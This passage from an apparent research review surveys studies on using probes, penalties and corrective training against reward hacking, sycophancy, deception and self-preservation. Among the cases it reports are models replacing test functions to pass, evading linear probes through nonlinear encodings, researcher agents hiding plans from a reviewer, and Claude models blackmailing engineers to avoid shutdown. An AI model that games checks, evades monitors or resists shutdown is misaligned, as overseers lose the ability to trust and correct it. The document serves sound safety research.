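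These results are limited evidence of a difference between the methods. Each condition ran once, and the penalty's apparent benefit in fine-tuning was a difference of three responses across 100 prompts. The methods also differed in two ways. Preference training used scores from the original model, while fine-tuning sent gradients through the probe, and either difference could explain why only fine-tuning weakened the probe. Toxicity is also easy to recognize in text, so it is a mild test of whether a model will hide something.

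### Rewards for correcting false claims

Goodfire has since tried the frozen-copy design on a larger model, Google's Gemma-3-12B. *Features as Rewards*, published in February 2026, describes the attempt, which aimed to reduce hallucinations (false claims presented as fact). Goodfire trained probes on claims that another model had checked by web search. One probe located factual claims in Gemma's text, and another flagged those that were probably false. Gemma then wrote a correction or retraction, and two more probes graded it to produce the reward.

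Using a detector that reads the model's internal state was attractive partly because it was cheaper. About 360 training steps cost roughly $2,500, which would have paid for only three to five steps with a web-searching model as the judge.

Hallucinations fell by 58%, but this figure includes the effect of using the probes while the model was running. About 10 points came from the trained model making fewer false claims before any correction. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into the text, which kept later sentences from building on earlier mistakes, and 12.5 came from the corrections fixing individual claims. Inserting corrections reduced hallucinations by 24.9 points even with the untrained model.

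The grading probes worked as well on the trained model as on the original. Goodfire concludes that the model could change its behavior far more easily than its representations. But the frozen copy removed any direct incentive to change the representations, and the reward came from the probes' grades, with no competing reward for false claims. A coding agent that can pass its tests by cheating has more to gain from evading a probe.

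### The penalty on cheating

Goodfire's second study, by Fel and colleagues, includes that harder case. Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* describes the main experiment. The researchers gave models math puzzles and a file containing the answers, and told them not to open the file. Ordinary training taught the models to open it almost every time. When the researchers used a probe for reward hacking to penalize the models, the rate fell to near zero.

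The researchers then gave the models chess problems, again with an answer file. A model trained on the mathematics puzzles without the penalty looked at the answers 99% of the time, compared with less than 1% for a model trained with it. Researchers can check without the probe whether a model opened the file, so this is better evidence of removal than a low probe score would be. The result shows that the penalty's effect transferred to a new subject, but not to a new kind of cheating, because the forbidden act was the same in both.

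The penalty could still make the probe less reliable. When Fel and colleagues let gradients flow through the probe's score, training suppressed hacking, but the original probe became much worse at detecting hacks. A linear probe refitted to the trained model could detect them again. In their runs without such gradients, the original probe stayed largely reliable. In a separate experiment on harmful answers, they compared training with a fixed probe on a frozen copy of the model to training with probes that they kept updating. Training with the frozen copy led to fewer harmful answers at the same level of usefulness and left the trained model easier to monitor.

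Another of their methods penalizes a model for using a concept, not for representing it. They applied it to sycophancy, which they measured by how often a model changed its answer when a user insisted that it was wrong. A judge found sycophancy in less than 1% of the training data, so filtering the data hardly helped. The penalty reduced sycophancy in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters while preserving their general abilities. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the original probe's score fell from 0.981 to 0.931, but a refitted probe still had a perfect score. This method may degrade probes less because the model can still represent a concept as long as the concept doesn't influence its choice.

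### How a concept escapes a probe

When a probe stops detecting a concept, the model may still represent it. Fel and colleagues found that the concept can move to a different direction in the activations, disappear from the layer the probe reads, or persist in a form that no linear probe can read.

Finally, the model could encode the concept in a form that a linear probe can't read. Suppose two activations are either both 1 or both −1 when a model is cheating, and have opposite signs when it is not. Each activation averages zero in both cases, so no weighted sum can reliably separate the two cases. The product of the activations is 1 during cheating and −1 otherwise, so a probe that can multiply would separate them perfectly. Later layers of the network can also compute this product and continue to use the concept.

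Fel and colleagues observed this in an image classifier after using a standard method to erase information about each picture's background. At the treated layer, the original linear probe scored 0.44 and a refitted one 0.59, both close to chance. A nonlinear probe scored above 0.98, and linear probes worked again within the next two layers. They therefore recommend testing a series of monitors after training: the original probe, a refitted linear one, a nonlinear one, a probe on another layer, and a separate model that reads only inputs or outputs.

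Refitting a probe requires correctly labeled examples of misbehavior, which the researchers had because they knew which attempts were hacks. If a model learned to cheat in a way that nobody recognized, its developer would label those attempts as honest, and the new probe would learn the same mistake.

### Hidden hacks that training never finds

In a small 2026 experiment, a researcher tested whether a probe could give early warning of reward hacking in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with about half a billion weights. The model had to evaluate sums from left to right. The researcher planted a fault in the checker so that it also accepted the result of treating every minus sign as a plus. At first the model never found the fault. The researcher then printed this wrong answer in the prompt as a hint, gave an example of copying it, and made the sums longer. Within about five training steps, the model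 copied the hint every time, and its true accuracy fell from 64% to zero.

A probe detected the copying almost perfectly (0.998), but so did a simple comparison of the answer with the hint. The researcher then tried to induce a hack that a probe would be useful for. The checker now required several lines of working but didn't test whether they were correct, so the model could earn the reward by writing plausible steps and then the hinted number. But the hack rate reached 6% only once and was otherwise zero, while true accuracy rose from 78% to 91%.

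This supports the objection that concealment may be too rare for training to reinforce. The researcher ran the experiment once, on a very small model, and did not penalize anything the probe detected. Honest work was also easy enough to be rewarded often. A stronger model on a harder task might produce fake working often enough for training to reinforce it, as Cundy and Gleave's models did with evasive lies.

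### The dispute over training on internal signals

People disagree partly because they have different designs in mind. Tom McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, argues for using interpretability in training without "fighting gradient descent", which the company takes to include keeping gradients out of the probe. Cundy and Gleave think optimizing against a monitor is generally unwise, but they expect developers to do it anyway to save money. They conclude that it can work if the probe catches more than 90% of misbehavior, the model explores little, training keeps the model close to an honest reference model, and the developer keeps other monitors out of training to check for evasion. Wehner and Fritz also think it can work when developers can retrain their probes.

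Wehner and Fritz cite Gupta and Jenner's finding that models can learn to evade ordinary linear probes during reinforcement learning, although probes that respond to the strongest signal in a response, rather than the average signal, held up better. Fel and colleagues cite the *Obfuscation Atlas* by Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) both as an example of rewards from internal features and in connection with evasion. Fel and colleagues prefer the word "circumvention" to "obfuscation" because it doesn't suggest that the model intends to hide anything.

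Nobody knows whether larger models will be more or less likely to learn to evade the detector. According to Booth, Goodfire has tested its penalty only on models about 1/300th the size of the leading ones. Thomas Fel expects larger models to have cleaner internal representations, which would make probes more accurate. Cundy and Gleave also expect better probes, but they point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, so a handful of undetected lies might be enough to teach evasion. They found no clear trend with size in their own tests, which used models with up to 8 billion weights.

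Goodfire has a commercial interest in the answer. It publishes its research but charges other AI companies for its interpretability tools, and investors valued it at $1.25 billion in February 2026. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI has held talks with the company about an acquisition or partnership. McGrath told Booth that the technique could be among the biggest advances in alignment so far if it scales and Goodfire overcomes any loss of monitorability. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Boston University, agreed that it "could be a breakthrough", but said its usefulness would depend partly on whether the gains justify the human effort needed to identify and interpret the internal patterns.

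A developer can also use a probe without penalizing what it detects. One proposal is to watch the probe's readings during training, stop when they rise, find the tasks where the model has suddenly improved, and fix the faults that let it cheat.

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, propose using a detector to confine what the model learns from a flagged hack to a designated set of weights, which the developer deletes after training. In their tests, deleting those weights could prevent even hacks that the detector had missed, and the model still learned the intended task. They used small models and simple detectors that read text, so it is not yet clear how well the method would work with a probe.

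## How accurate must the detector be, and does repeating the cycle help?

Developers usually search a model for failures, penalize what they find, and then search the corrected model again. *Political sycophancy as a model organism of scheming* describes one version of this loop, in which developers look for honeypots (realistic situations in which the model seems able to misbehave unnoticed) and train the model not to misbehave in them. Software can do much of this work. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) presents an agent that fine-tunes a model, with very little human help, to reduce failures such as sycophancy and political bias.

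One prediction is that each round of the cycle leaves fewer failures, and another is that it leaves subtler ones. *Why “training against scheming” is hard* compares the model to a stock trader whose bonuses, promotions and status all depend on profit. Under enough pressure, such a trader learns to break the law in whatever way is hardest to detect.

Both predictions can come true at once, even if the model learns nothing about hiding. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model has 100 ways of failing, 80 obvious and 20 subtle. A search finds 90% of the obvious failures and 10% of the subtle ones, and each correction removes only the failure it targets.

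| Round | Failures at the start | Subtle ones among them | Failures found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 74 |
| 2 | 26 | 18 | 9 |
| 3 | 17 | 16 | 2 |

The number of failures found drops by 97% between the first round and the third, but about 15 of the original 100 remain, nearly all of them subtle. Fewer would remain if correcting one failure also removed similar ones, and more would remain if the corrections made subtle failures more common.

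*When should we train against a scheming monitor* applies similar reasoning to schemers, models that behave well to protect hidden goals. Suppose a developer gives a model a 30% chance of being aligned, a 60% chance of being a schemer the monitor would catch, and a 10% chance of being a schemer the monitor would miss. The developer trains until the monitor raises no more alarms. If training favors neither remaining possibility, their chances rise in proportion, to 75% for an aligned model and 25% for an undetected schemer. The essay concludes that, on this assumption, a developer worried about catastrophe should almost never train against such a monitor.

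The conclusion depends on whether training generalizes. In this example, training would have to triple the ratio of aligned models to undetected schemers, from 3:1 to 9:1, just to keep the chance of an undetected schemer at 10%.

### The accuracy a penalty needs

In December 2025, Wong and colleagues released a benchmark for comparing detectors and ways of using them. They trained Qwen3-4B on medium and hard programming problems from the practice site LeetCode. The prompt named the function that would test the solution, but didn't mention that the model could replace this function by writing its own. Before training, the model tried to replace it in 0.09% of its answers. With no intervention, the model found the loophole in every run within about 100 training steps. The trained models cheated on 79% of test problems, and in another 14% they replaced the test function even though their solution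 was correct.

The researchers used the detectors either to penalize flagged attempts or to screen them out. The penalty for each flagged attempt equaled the reward for a correct solution. Attempts that were screened out had no effect on the weights. Each combination of detector and method had three runs, which differed only in their random seeds.

With a detector that made no mistakes, penalties reduced cheating to about 0%, and screening reduced it to 0.9%. The models also solved more problems than a model trained without the loophole, which surprised the researchers, so correction doesn't have to make a model worse at its task. The tests changed the name of the function but kept the same loophole, so they don't show whether the models would have cheated in other ways.

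Models trained with less accurate detectors solved fewer coding problems. Across runs, the correlation between detector accuracy and the share of problems solved was 0.75 for penalties and 0.83 for screening. Accuracy had no significant relationship with cheating. A language model acting as judge was right only about half the time during training, yet penalties based on its verdicts still gave some protection. It caught roughly 85% to 95% of the cheating, so most of its mistakes must have been false alarms. A single accuracy figure combines missed cheating, which lets the behavior spread, with false alarms, which mainly interfere with learning the task.

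Most runs ended either with almost no cheating or with a rate of 40% to 60%, so one unlucky seed could change a result. Penalties from a simulated detector with 90% accuracy left an average cheating rate of 15%, because one of the three runs failed, while penalties from a probe with only 80% accuracy left no cheating. Wong and colleagues suggest the probe may have responded to early signs of cheating, but chance could also explain the difference, since real detectors had no such advantage in their later paper.

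The failed run shows why accuracy alone can't settle whether a penalty will work. A successful cheat earned 3 points, plus 0.5 for correct formatting. The penalty was 3, so a detected cheat kept 0.5 and an undetected one earned 3.5. At a detection rate of 90%, the average was

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

An honest wrong answer earned 0.5, so cheating still earned more on average on problems the model couldn't solve. The detector missed a few cheats around step 50, and by step 100 cheating made up about a fifth of all attempts. A penalty of 4 would have lowered the average reward for cheating to −0.1.

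In the earlier payoff model, cheating on an impossible task stops being worthwhile once the penalty F exceeds R/d, where d is the fraction of cheating the detector catches. With R = 3, the penalty must exceed 3.3 if the detector catches 90% of cheating, 4.3 if it catches 70%, and 6 if it catches half. A poor detector can therefore work with a large enough penalty, but only if it catches every form of cheating at about the same rate. Larger penalties also make false alarms more harmful.

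### Penalties or screening

At equal detector accuracy, screened models solved 2.3 percentage points more coding problems than penalized ones (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3). But cheating rose above 20% in four screening runs and only one penalty run. Penalties also protected against cheating more reliably than inoculation prompting, which adds a request to cheat to the training prompts and removes it afterwards.

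Screening has the weakness that it never pushes the model away from cheating. Even with the perfect detector, the screened models increasingly wrote their own test functions. The detector counted an attempt as cheating only if the solution failed the real tests, so a correct solution with a replaced test function still earned its reward. This maintained a habit closely related to cheating, along with a little real cheating.

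The other weakness appears when the detector flags too many attempts. If screening leaves only 26 of the 256 attempts in a batch, and 13 of those are cheats the detector missed, then half of what the model learns from is cheating.

In a run with the language-model judge, the average answer grew to more than 1,000 tokens, far longer than in other runs, and the judge misjudged well over half of the longest answers. It began to discard nearly every answer, and the few cheats that got through came to dominate the answers. In a run with the probe, the answers gained more code comments, including some that misdescribed the code. The evidence for the change in comments is weaker because it comes from another language model's comparison of sample answers.

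Detector accuracy fell by about 16 points between the first and last ten steps in runs that ended in cheating, but changed little or improved in the others. Wong and colleagues had too few runs that ended in cheating to conclude that evasion caused the drop.

Developers can also repeat the cycle to improve the detector itself. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran a contest between attackers and defenders in which the first monitor missed up to 67% of attacks and the best third-round monitor missed at most 6%.

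### Penalties that name one habit at a time

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* repeats the cycle within a single training run. The reward comes from a preference model trained on people's choices, but this model also rewards some habits that don't make a response better. When the researchers trained a counseling model on this reward alone, its reward kept rising, while its score on a separate counseling benchmark rose and then fell. In creative writing, almost every story ended up containing the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

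To counter this, a large language model reads 32 recent responses and their scores every five training steps. It looks for a flaw that the higher-scoring responses share and writes a short description of it. The description joins a list of penalties if the flaw appears in responses to at least two prompts and no current penalty covers it. The list gains at most one penalty each time. A smaller model checks every response against the whole list, and the reward becomes

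r − 0.5n

where r is the preference model's score and n is the number of listed flaws in the response. A penalty leaves the list only when none of the sampled responses triggers it.

The list of penalties tends to grow because the most common flaws become much less frequent but persist at low rates, so their penalties stay while the method adds new ones. Rare flaws vanished within a few steps, and the method retired their penalties. Over 200 steps, it wrote 20 penalties for counseling and 15 for creative writing.

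The results support the prediction that repeated correction leaves fewer failures. By the end, the average counseling reply contained fewer than two of the 20 flaws with penalties and more than four without them. Late in training, the penalized model scored 3.84 on the counseling benchmark's 1-to-6 scale, and the unpenalized model scored 3.39. Training did not use the benchmark, so the penalized model had not simply learned to pass the flaw checks. The same language model wrote the penalties and graded the benchmark, but two other graders also rated the penalized model higher, by similar or larger margins.

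But the penalties seem to have had little effect on habits they didn't describe. Without penalties, the share of counseling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. With the evolving penalties, it rose the same way at first, even though the method had already written penalties for needless elaboration and for asking several questions at once. It stopped rising only when a penalty explicitly covered such openings. The penalty for conversational filler, added at step 47, gives "Okay, so" as an example.

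Some habits also seem to have returned in slightly different forms. The method wrote a penalty for unrequested scientific explanations at step 25, then four more for unrequested explanations of techniques or symptoms at steps 57, 102, 162 and 177. This looks like the "nearest unblocked strategy" problem, but the duplicate check may have let through new descriptions of the same habit.

These were habits of style, and there is no obvious reason a penalty for long explanations should stop a model from opening with "Okay". But a penalty for one kind of lie might well reduce other kinds, as the penalties in *Countdown-Code* reduced cheating outside the puzzle. The counseling experiment is therefore a reason not to assume that a penalty will generalize, but it isn't evidence that a penalty can't.

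The researchers also tried to repair the preference model itself. To the roughly 30,000 pairs of responses in its original training data, they added about 15,000 more, each with a good reply and one that showed a listed flaw. When they trained on the new preference model, scores on the counseling benchmark rose and fell as before, and the flaws that appeared were mostly different. The repair had removed some opportunities for reward hacking, but others remained.

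### Whether the automated researchers fitted the measure

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) ran the largest test of repeated correction in this section. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, teams of Claude Opus 4.8 agents tried to reduce ten failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking and reward hacking. For up to 48 hours, each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, and saw its scores on three to five public benchmarks. Most methods trained the model on its own better answers rather than using negative rewards.

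A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. The agents maximized the geometric mean of these scores, which falls to zero if even one benchmark shows no improvement. The best methods closed 26% of the gap for sycophancy, 67% for jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into harmful answers), 82% for deception and 96% for reward hacking.

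After so many attempts, a method might do well by fitting the benchmarks without changing the underlying tendency. The researchers therefore made three further checks:

- On a benchmark the agents never saw, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures.
- In Petri audits, where another model invents scenarios and questions the target over one, three or five turns, the selected methods reduced misbehavior in almost every case.
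- The methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

These checks rule out the simplest kind of fitting, which was a real danger. When Chen and colleagues let a team optimize only one benchmark for prompt injection (hidden instructions in the material a model reads), its best method closed 70.9% of the gap. The same method closed only 2.0% of the gap on a second prompt-injection benchmark and made the model worse on a third (−11.9%). Three teams that each optimized a single jailbreak benchmark also made progress on it, but their best methods had almost no average effect on benchmarks they hadn't optimized. The researchers rejected some methods that had raised the score by making the model refuse nearly everything, including harmless requests. Using a broader set of detectors evidently made a large difference.

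The checks are weaker evidence about the disposition as a whole. By design, the unseen benchmark tests the same mechanism as the ones the agents optimized. The deception benchmarks, for example, all concern lying under pressure. The researchers deliberately excluded cases where a model lies because someone instructs it to, which would involve a different mechanism. For power seeking, the unseen benchmark used other games from a collection the agents had already used. The Petri audits use new scenarios, but they target the same behavior as the benchmarks.

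The researchers also used the unseen benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to audit and try on larger models. They did not use the audits to choose anything, which makes the audits the cleaner test. For two failures, they audited methods from different places in the ranking. Almost all the improvement in the audits came between the bottom and the middle of the ranking, so some of the benchmark gains between the middle and the top may have been specific to those benchmarks.

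The methods also reduced ability in ways that did not fail the ability checks. Scores for following precise instructions fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The researchers rejected a method only if the drop was clearly larger than chance would explain, which with their sample sizes meant roughly 11 to 13 points.

A monitor that read the agents' work afterwards confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. Other agents disguised a forbidden plan from the reviewer or built training data that imitated a benchmark. None of these methods became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents were not trying hard to evade detection.

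The researchers did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. A model that recognized tests could also pass all three checks and misbehave elsewhere. In experiments on larger models, the researchers reduced this risk by rejecting methods that made a model more aware of being tested.

In one of those experiments, Claude Sonnet 5 corrected an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, closing 65% of the gap on the Petri audits with about 2,400 training examples. The version Anthropic released after its full alignment training closed 72%. But the agents were optimizing the Petri score, so the audits were no longer an independent check.

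## Does correcting a narrow behavior change the broader disposition?

Developers can correct only misbehavior that someone has noticed, so it matters whether the correction also reduces unnoticed misbehavior. The best-known evidence that narrow training can have broad effects comes from an experiment in which the training made a model worse.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code paired with answers that contained security flaws, using data adapted from *Sleeper Agents*. The resulting model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original GPT-4o's.

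Two controls help identify the cause. A model that Betley and colleagues trained on secure code stayed aligned, so fine-tuning on code alone does not produce the effect. Another model, trained on the same insecure code but with requests that gave a legitimate purpose for it, such as a computer security class, also stayed aligned. Since the code was the same, the broad effect must depend on what writing it implied. Slipping a flaw into a stranger's software is deceptive, while writing a flawed example for a class is helpful. The effects of a correction might also depend on the reason it implies for the right behavior.

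### The persona account

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the effect and looked for its cause inside the model. They trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice in eight domains, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of incorrect advice caused broad misalignment, and the matching sets of correct advice did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on incorrect car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

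Reinforcement learning had a similar effect when the grader rewarded wrong answers, even though the model received only a score for each attempt. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that training drew on something the model had already learned.

To find it, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's activations into many components, few of which are active at once. They compared the activity of 2.1 million components before and after the harmful fine-tuning and picked 1,000 candidates whose activity had risen. They then added each candidate to the original GPT-4o's activations to see whether it caused misbehavior. Ten components had strong effects, and subtracting them from the misaligned models' activations reduced the misbehavior. The most influential one, which the researchers call the "toxic persona", responds in ordinary text to quotations from morally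 questionable characters.

A model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its pretraining text. Strengthening one malicious character makes thousands of bad training answers more probable at once, but that character also behaves badly in other situations. When OpenAI rewarded reasoning models for bad answers, some wrote in their chain of thought that they were taking on a "bad boy" persona.

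However, the "persona" may be several related tendencies, and a correction could change some of them and leave others. Strengthening the toxic component made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate, while strengthening a component linked to satire did produce factual errors. Different training sets also led to different mixtures of misbehavior.

### What the reversal shows

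Wang and colleagues also reversed the misalignment with very little data. They took the model trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After 35 steps and about 120 examples, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, a single ambiguous case. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned after the same number of steps.

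By the end of the corrective training, though, the model trained on secure code was less likely to write insecure code than the one trained on health advice. Wang and colleagues suggest that data from the original domain reverses the harmful training more effectively, while data from another domain mainly suppresses its spread.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Let p be the strength of a shared persona and c the strength of a habit specific to code. As in the earlier backdoor example, a score z corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e^−z). The score for insecure code is p + c, and the score for a malicious answer to an unrelated question is p − 3. Training on code changes p and c equally, while training on health advice changes only p.

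| Stage | p | c | Insecure code | Malicious answers elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | −3 | −3 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| After insecure code | 1 | 1 | 88% | 12% |
| Then secure code | −2 | −2 | 2% | 0.7% |
| Or health advice instead | −2 | 1 | 27% | 0.7% |

The two corrections look identical on unrelated questions, but the health advice leaves the coding habit unchanged. If somebody trained the model on insecure code again and raised p and c by 1 each, the rate of insecure code would reach 73% after the health correction and 12% after the secure-code correction.

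The main experiments in *Persona Features* measure how far the misbehavior fell, not how fast it would return if the harmful training resumed. A fast return would suggest that the correction had masked the disposition, but only if the corrected model relearned the behavior faster than the original GPT-4o had learned it.

A low rate of misaligned answers also doesn't prove that the persona has returned to its original strength. When Wang and colleagues mixed 5% bad examples into an otherwise good dataset, the toxic component became clearly more active while the misalignment score stayed at 0%.

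If narrow bad training can reach a general disposition, narrow corrective training may be able to reach it too. The reversal supports this inference for a disposition that a few thousand examples had just produced in a model that previously behaved well, so the correction only had to restore the earlier behavior. A tendency that developed over a model's whole training could be harder to change. Anthropic found that misalignment that grew out of reward hacking persisted in some situations after ordinary safety training. Wang and colleagues say only that this specific type of misalignment is easy to mitigate. They also corrected the model with good examples, so the result doesn't show what a penalty on insecure code would have done.

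### Rewarding good traits

OpenAI later tested whether good behavior can spread in the same way. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5% of the data in an ordinary reinforcement learning run with conversations designed to reward fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. The conversations covered twelve domains. One conversation required caution about a risky firmware update, and another about withdrawing a patient's medication. A baseline model received the same amount of training on ordinary data alone.

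In further experiments, the researchers used only health conversations, or left out health and science. The table compares each model with the baseline.

| Beneficial conversations | Tests | Improved | Average gain, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All domains | Independent tests of alignment and benefit | 44 of 53 | 9.1 |
| All domains | The subset based on real usage data | 14 of 16 | 3.6 |
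| Health only | Alignment tests outside health | 17 of 19 | 11.3 |

Of the 53 differences in the first row, 30 were statistically significant improvements and 3 were significant regressions. The model trained without health or science conversations also improved on health tests. The health-only model's score for avoiding reward hacking on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40, although none of the added conversations were about code. That model's gain on a general test of misalignment could have been due to chance.

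The most useful control used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following instead of the traits. It produced no significant improvement on any of ten representative tests, while rewarding the traits improved results on seven. The improvement therefore depended on what training rewarded, not just on exposure to difficult situations.

The trait-trained model's refusal rate also rose, from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations. Refusals don't explain the whole effect, because the model still did better on 19 of 20 tests when Jagadeesh and colleagues compared only cases where neither model refused. It is harder to rule out that the model recognized when it was being tested. The gains on real usage data make it less likely that the model had merely learned to do well on artificial prompts, but those gains were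 smaller than the overall average.

The researchers also examined whether alignment behaves like one general disposition. Across OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5, scores on different alignment tests had an average correlation of only 0.107. A single underlying factor accounted for 28% of the variation, compared with 15% to 21% expected by chance. This is evidence of a weak shared tendency, so a developer can't assume that a model that improves on one test will also improve on the rest.

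### Teaching the reason for an act

Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers who planned to shut them down in fictional scenarios. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tried to correct this in Claude Sonnet 4 by training it on similar scenarios in which the model behaved well, but the correction failed. They measured how often the model took a harmful action in three kinds of honeypot: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing somebody for a crime.

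| Added training data | Tokens | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar honeypots, model declines to misbehave | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar honeypots, model declines and discusses its ethical reasons | 30 million | About 3% |
| The same kind of data, larger set | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

The second and third rows show the same choice of action, so the large difference between them must come from the rest of the response. In the last dataset, the model never faces a temptation itself, but advises a user who could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight. The rate was 19% when the researchers skipped the final step of rewriting each response to fit Claude's constitution, which sets out the character Anthropic wants the model to have.

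*Teaching Claude Why* also describes a correction that fixed the tested behavior but not the broader problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on artificial honeypots, had a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have that training. The two models differ in other ways, but the comparison fits the researchers' experiments, where training on honeypots reduced misbehavior on similar tests but not in separate automated audits. This looks like conditional suppression. The training also made the original test less useful for finding the remaining misbehavior.

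Kutasov and colleagues attribute the original failure mainly to a gap in Claude 4's safety training, which consisted mostly of conversations and included almost no tasks where the model used tools. They think that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on expectations from its pretraining data, which includes many stories about dangerous AI. In one sabotage test, the model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that its good behavior was partly tied to the Claude character. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, a shorter post about the same work, adds that alignment training reduced the problem only slightly in a smaller model and soon stopped helping.

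The team therefore trained a base model on a large set of synthetic documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems that behave well. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though the stories weren't about blackmail.

### How documents can change what examples teach

A set of good examples can be consistent with several principles. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of Llama-3.1-8B on the same examples of cheese preferences, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. They had first trained one copy on documents that attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. After training on the same examples, the first model preferred cheaper options in art and transportation, while the second took more pro-American positions on political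 questions.

Midtraining means training a model on such documents between pretraining and fine-tuning. A model spec is a developer's description of how its model should behave. Li and colleagues wrote a spec about self-preservation, with arguments for why a model should accept being replaced. They then tested models as company email agents that learn of plans to replace them and could do harm to prevent the replacement. All the fine-tuning examples were short conversations without tools.

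| Training | Qwen2.5-32B, harmful actions | Qwen3-32B, harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction-tuned model | 68% | 54% |
| Good examples with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Midtraining on the spec, then good examples | 5% | 7% |

Midtraining alone did much less than the combination. It also reduced the number of examples needed by a factor of about 40 for Qwen2.5 and between 10 and 60 for Qwen3. But with enough examples that included written reasoning, Qwen3 did about as well without midtraining, and both versions came close to zero. Midtraining may therefore be a more efficient way to reach a result that a developer could also reach with more examples, at least on this test.

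These studies suggest that training a model on the trait or reason behind the right act is more likely to change a broad disposition than correcting the act alone. A model that stops blackmailing people in training after being penalized for it might have become less willing to coerce people in general, or only less willing to do so in emails about its replacement. Training that includes explanations and varied examples could make the broader change more likely.

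However, none of the studies tested this contrast with a penalty. Anthropic's weakest correction also used examples of good behavior. OpenAI's trait training used reinforcement learning, so it discouraged low-scoring responses as a penalty would, but its scores depended on general traits in many situations.

The explanation may also matter less than the extra detail it provides. Li and colleagues compared a spec of five bare rules with two longer versions of equal length, one that explained the values behind the rules and one that added more specific rules. Both additions reduced misbehavior, but the explanations were better at preventing models from twisting a rule to justify harm. On Qwen2.5, this twisting happened in 20% of cases with bare rules, 12% with extra rules and 2% with explanations. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* gives an example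 in which a model describes its own deletion as the kind of irreversible action a rule is meant to prevent.

Training on good traits can also generalize in ways the developer didn't want. In Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, researchers tried to teach Gemini 3 Flash to ask for clarification when a request was unclear. Each training example was reasonable, but the model began asking for clarification even when asked "What is 1+1?". After they improved the data, fine-tuning on conversations helped on all four safety tests, and midtraining helped on most. Their early midtrained models could name the desired traits but did not reliably show them in conversation.

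### Tests that resemble the training

The tests may have more in common with the training than their subjects suggest. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that a test of cheating on code and a conversation about honest medical advice could both depend on a tendency toward honesty. They regard this as part of their hypothesis, since they hoped to change a common tendency, but it makes the results weaker evidence about misbehavior with a different cause. The overlap is more direct in *Model Spec Midtraining*, where the spec discusses the same fear of replacement that the tests provoke.

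New failures also keep appearing. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes frontier models that sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabeled data and coached whistleblowers. These failures may be unrelated to the tendency behind blackmail, but a developer who tested only for blackmail would have missed them.

### Pressure after the correction

A broad correction is of limited use if later training undoes it. The evidence on whether such corrections survive later training is mixed, and few experiments apply strong pressure to reverse them.

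OpenAI's trait-trained model resisted harmful instructions better than the baseline. When both models were prompted to give poor medical guidance, the baseline's average score on five health and mental health tests fell from 0.395 to 0.144, and the trait-trained model's fell from 0.455 to 0.336. Both responded about equally to a prompt that encouraged careful guidance, so the trait-trained model had not become harder to steer in general.

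Jagadeesh and colleagues then fine-tuned a trait-trained model to give bad medical advice. Its score on HealthBench, a medical test, dropped by 0.31, almost as much as the comparison model's 0.35. But its score on the general misalignment test dropped by only 0.08, compared with 0.36 for the comparison model. The harmful behavior spread much less outside medicine. The trait-trained model had gone through a stage of reinforcement learning that the comparison model had not, so the researchers can't tell whether the protection came from rewarding good traits or from reinforcement learning in general. They also warn that training could entrench an undesirable persona just as firmly.

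Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents lasted through reinforcement learning, but that training also rewarded harmless behavior, so it pushed in the same direction as the documents. They do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat on tasks that reward cheating.

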